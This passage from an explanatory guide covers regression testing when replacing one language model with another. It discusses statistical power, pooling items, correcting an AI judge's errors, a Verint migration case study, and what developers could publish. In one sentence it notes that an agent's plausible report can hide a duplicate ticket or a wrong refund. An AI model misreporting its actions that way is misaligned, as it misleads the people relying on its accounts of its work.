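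The stricter cut-off is about the same as the one Xu and Wu's false-discovery correction would set if it flagged a tenth of the items. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a tester would need roughly 70 attempts per model at the ordinary cut-off and 115 at the stricter one.

Ten attempts per item can still reveal collapses. At the ordinary cut-off, they would detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 20% about 84% of the time. Testers with a limited budget can try every item ten times, then rerun the suspicious ones with many more attempts. They should base the verdict only on the new attempts, because some items will have looked suspicious by chance.

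Pooling results from related questions takes far fewer attempts than testing each question thoroughly. Suppose a category contains 20 questions about dates, and the probability of passing falls from 90% to 70% on all of them. Five attempts at each question give 100 attempts per model, enough to detect the fall more than 90% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each question thoroughly, with 50 attempts, would take 1,000 attempts per model.

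But pooling hides losses, just as an aggregate score does. If the success rate on one question in a category of 20 falls from 90% to zero and the others stay the same, the category average drops by only 4.5 points, which the pooled test would usually miss. Testing that question alone would probably catch the loss even with five attempts, though not necessarily after correction for multiple tests. Testers therefore need to examine both individual questions and categories, and should define the categories before they see the results.

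They also have to choose between more questions and more attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to varying answers. With N questions and K attempts at each, the uncertainty in the average difference between two models is

standard error = √[(V_questions + V_answers / K) / N],

where V_questions is the variance of the true differences across questions and V_answers is the variance that comes from answering once. Extra attempts reduce only the second part, while extra questions reduce both. For a fixed number of answers, more questions therefore give a better estimate for the category, but more attempts make it easier to tell which items changed.

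Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the gap between their scores would normally have to be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

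When a test finds no loss, testers should work out how large a loss it could have missed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends calculating how many prompts a comparison needs to detect a given gap. For an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of size δ at the 5% level, the standard formula is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the differences between the two models' scores on each item. If each model answers once and about 10% of items flip in each direction, V is 0.2. Detecting a two-point drop then takes about 3,900 items, so a 300-item test that finds "no significant difference" can't rule out a drop of that size.

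### Interpret the failures

Testers should score format and content separately because errors in each need different fixes. If the answer is right but the software can't read it, a clearer instruction or a small program that tidies the output may be enough. When an agent changes records, testers should score the final records, since a plausible report from the agent can hide a duplicate ticket or a wrong refund.

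Testers should also read the test items whose scores changed most. When Toloka did this, it found tasks with faulty grading, such as one that rejected a correct time because the time zone was missing. Removing the faulty tasks moved its results by no more than 0.2 points, but in a small test set, one such task could look like a real loss. Recording how much text each model produces is useful too. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5, which could raise a customer's bill even where the answers were equally good.

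Before deciding, testers can use model diffing to look for changes outside their list and check any they find on new prompts. They should then try to recover the abilities that seem lost. If they adjust the prompt using half of the failed items and test it on the other half, they can tell whether the new prompt restores the ability or only fixes the examples used to adjust it.

| Result | Reasonable response |
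|---|---|
| No loss above the agreed limits, in a test sensitive enough to find one | Accept the upgrade, starting with a small share of traffic |
| A loss that a new prompt repairs on fresh items | Adapt the prompt, then rerun all the tests in case it breaks something else |
| A loss confined to one kind of request | Send those requests to the old model or another model |
| A serious loss with no workaround | Delay the upgrade or choose a different replacement |

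Sending whole categories of requests to the old model is more practical than predicting individual failures, since Sheng and Lu found that such predictions did not reliably raise accuracy. But this works only until the developer retires the old model. The software should also report failed calls clearly. Kim describes an application that identified every dog as a golden retriever because its error handling hid the retirement of its model.

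### A migration in a commercial product

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that answers questions from supplied documents. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to help customer-service staff. Casey and colleagues took eleven models that had passed checks on privacy, bias, cost and availability, and compared them on output format, correctness, speed, style and how often they answered "I don't know".

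Both GPT-OSS models failed because they didn't reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it. Casey and colleagues rejected three other models because they could not show with confidence that these were better than the old one. This rule is stricter than rejecting only models that are clearly worse, and it protects better against unnoticed losses. They chose Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

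To measure correctness they used an AI judge, after checking its verdicts against human grades. On the company's own questions, the judge accepted an estimated 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. Their correction assumes that any answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it. An accepted answer then has a

0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%

chance of being correct, and a rejected one has a 13% chance.

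This correction makes losses look smaller than they are. If a model's true accuracy fell by 10 points, the share of answers the judge accepted would fall by 5.3 points, and the corrected estimate by only about 3. Casey and colleagues can still tell which model is better, but their estimates of how much better are too low. A more suitable correction would be

true accuracy = (share accepted − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375),

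which recovers the full 10 points, although uncertainty about the judge's error rates would make the result less precise.

They also tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimiser, but found no clear overall gain. The optimised prompts raised correctness on the company's questions but made the model say "I don't know" more often. They did not improve correctness on HotpotQA, a public question set. The choice of prompt mattered much more in Ma and colleagues' study, so other prompts are worth testing, though they may not help.

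The framework helps with choosing a replacement quickly, but it is weak at finding hidden losses. It compares averages over two fairly small sets of English questions, although the product serves customers in several languages. Qwen3-32B could pass every step and still be worse than the old model at one kind of question or in one language.

### What developers could publish

Developers could save their customers much of this work. They often run successive models on the same benchmarks for a launch announcement, so they may already have results for every item. The most useful things to publish would be:

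- the number of attempts and correct answers for each item and model, with the prompts, settings and dates;
- churn in each category, with gains and losses shown separately;
- a list of known losses, including those found in internal testing or reported by early users.

Publishing test questions would let future models train on them, but a developer can publish results without the questions, as Toloka did for its private tasks. Customers could still see from category labels roughly where the losses were. Commercial reluctance is probably a bigger obstacle to publishing, because competitors could quote a list of losses.

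Chishti and colleagues report that model providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions or provide data that customers' software could check automatically. System cards sometimes show a decline, as Anthropic's did for long-context retrieval in Claude Opus 4.7, but they generally give only average scores. There is little sign that developers of commercial models publish churn or compare one release with the next item by item. Outsiders have done this for recent GPT models. Xu and Wu released their full set of answers, and Toloka released a table of individual test results.

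Public results would be most useful for deciding where to test more heavily. For example, if a company that processes contracts knew that the new model had become worse at finding one of several similar passages, it could run more of its tests on long documents. Customers would still need their own tests, since few of them use a model for the same things that benchmarks cover.
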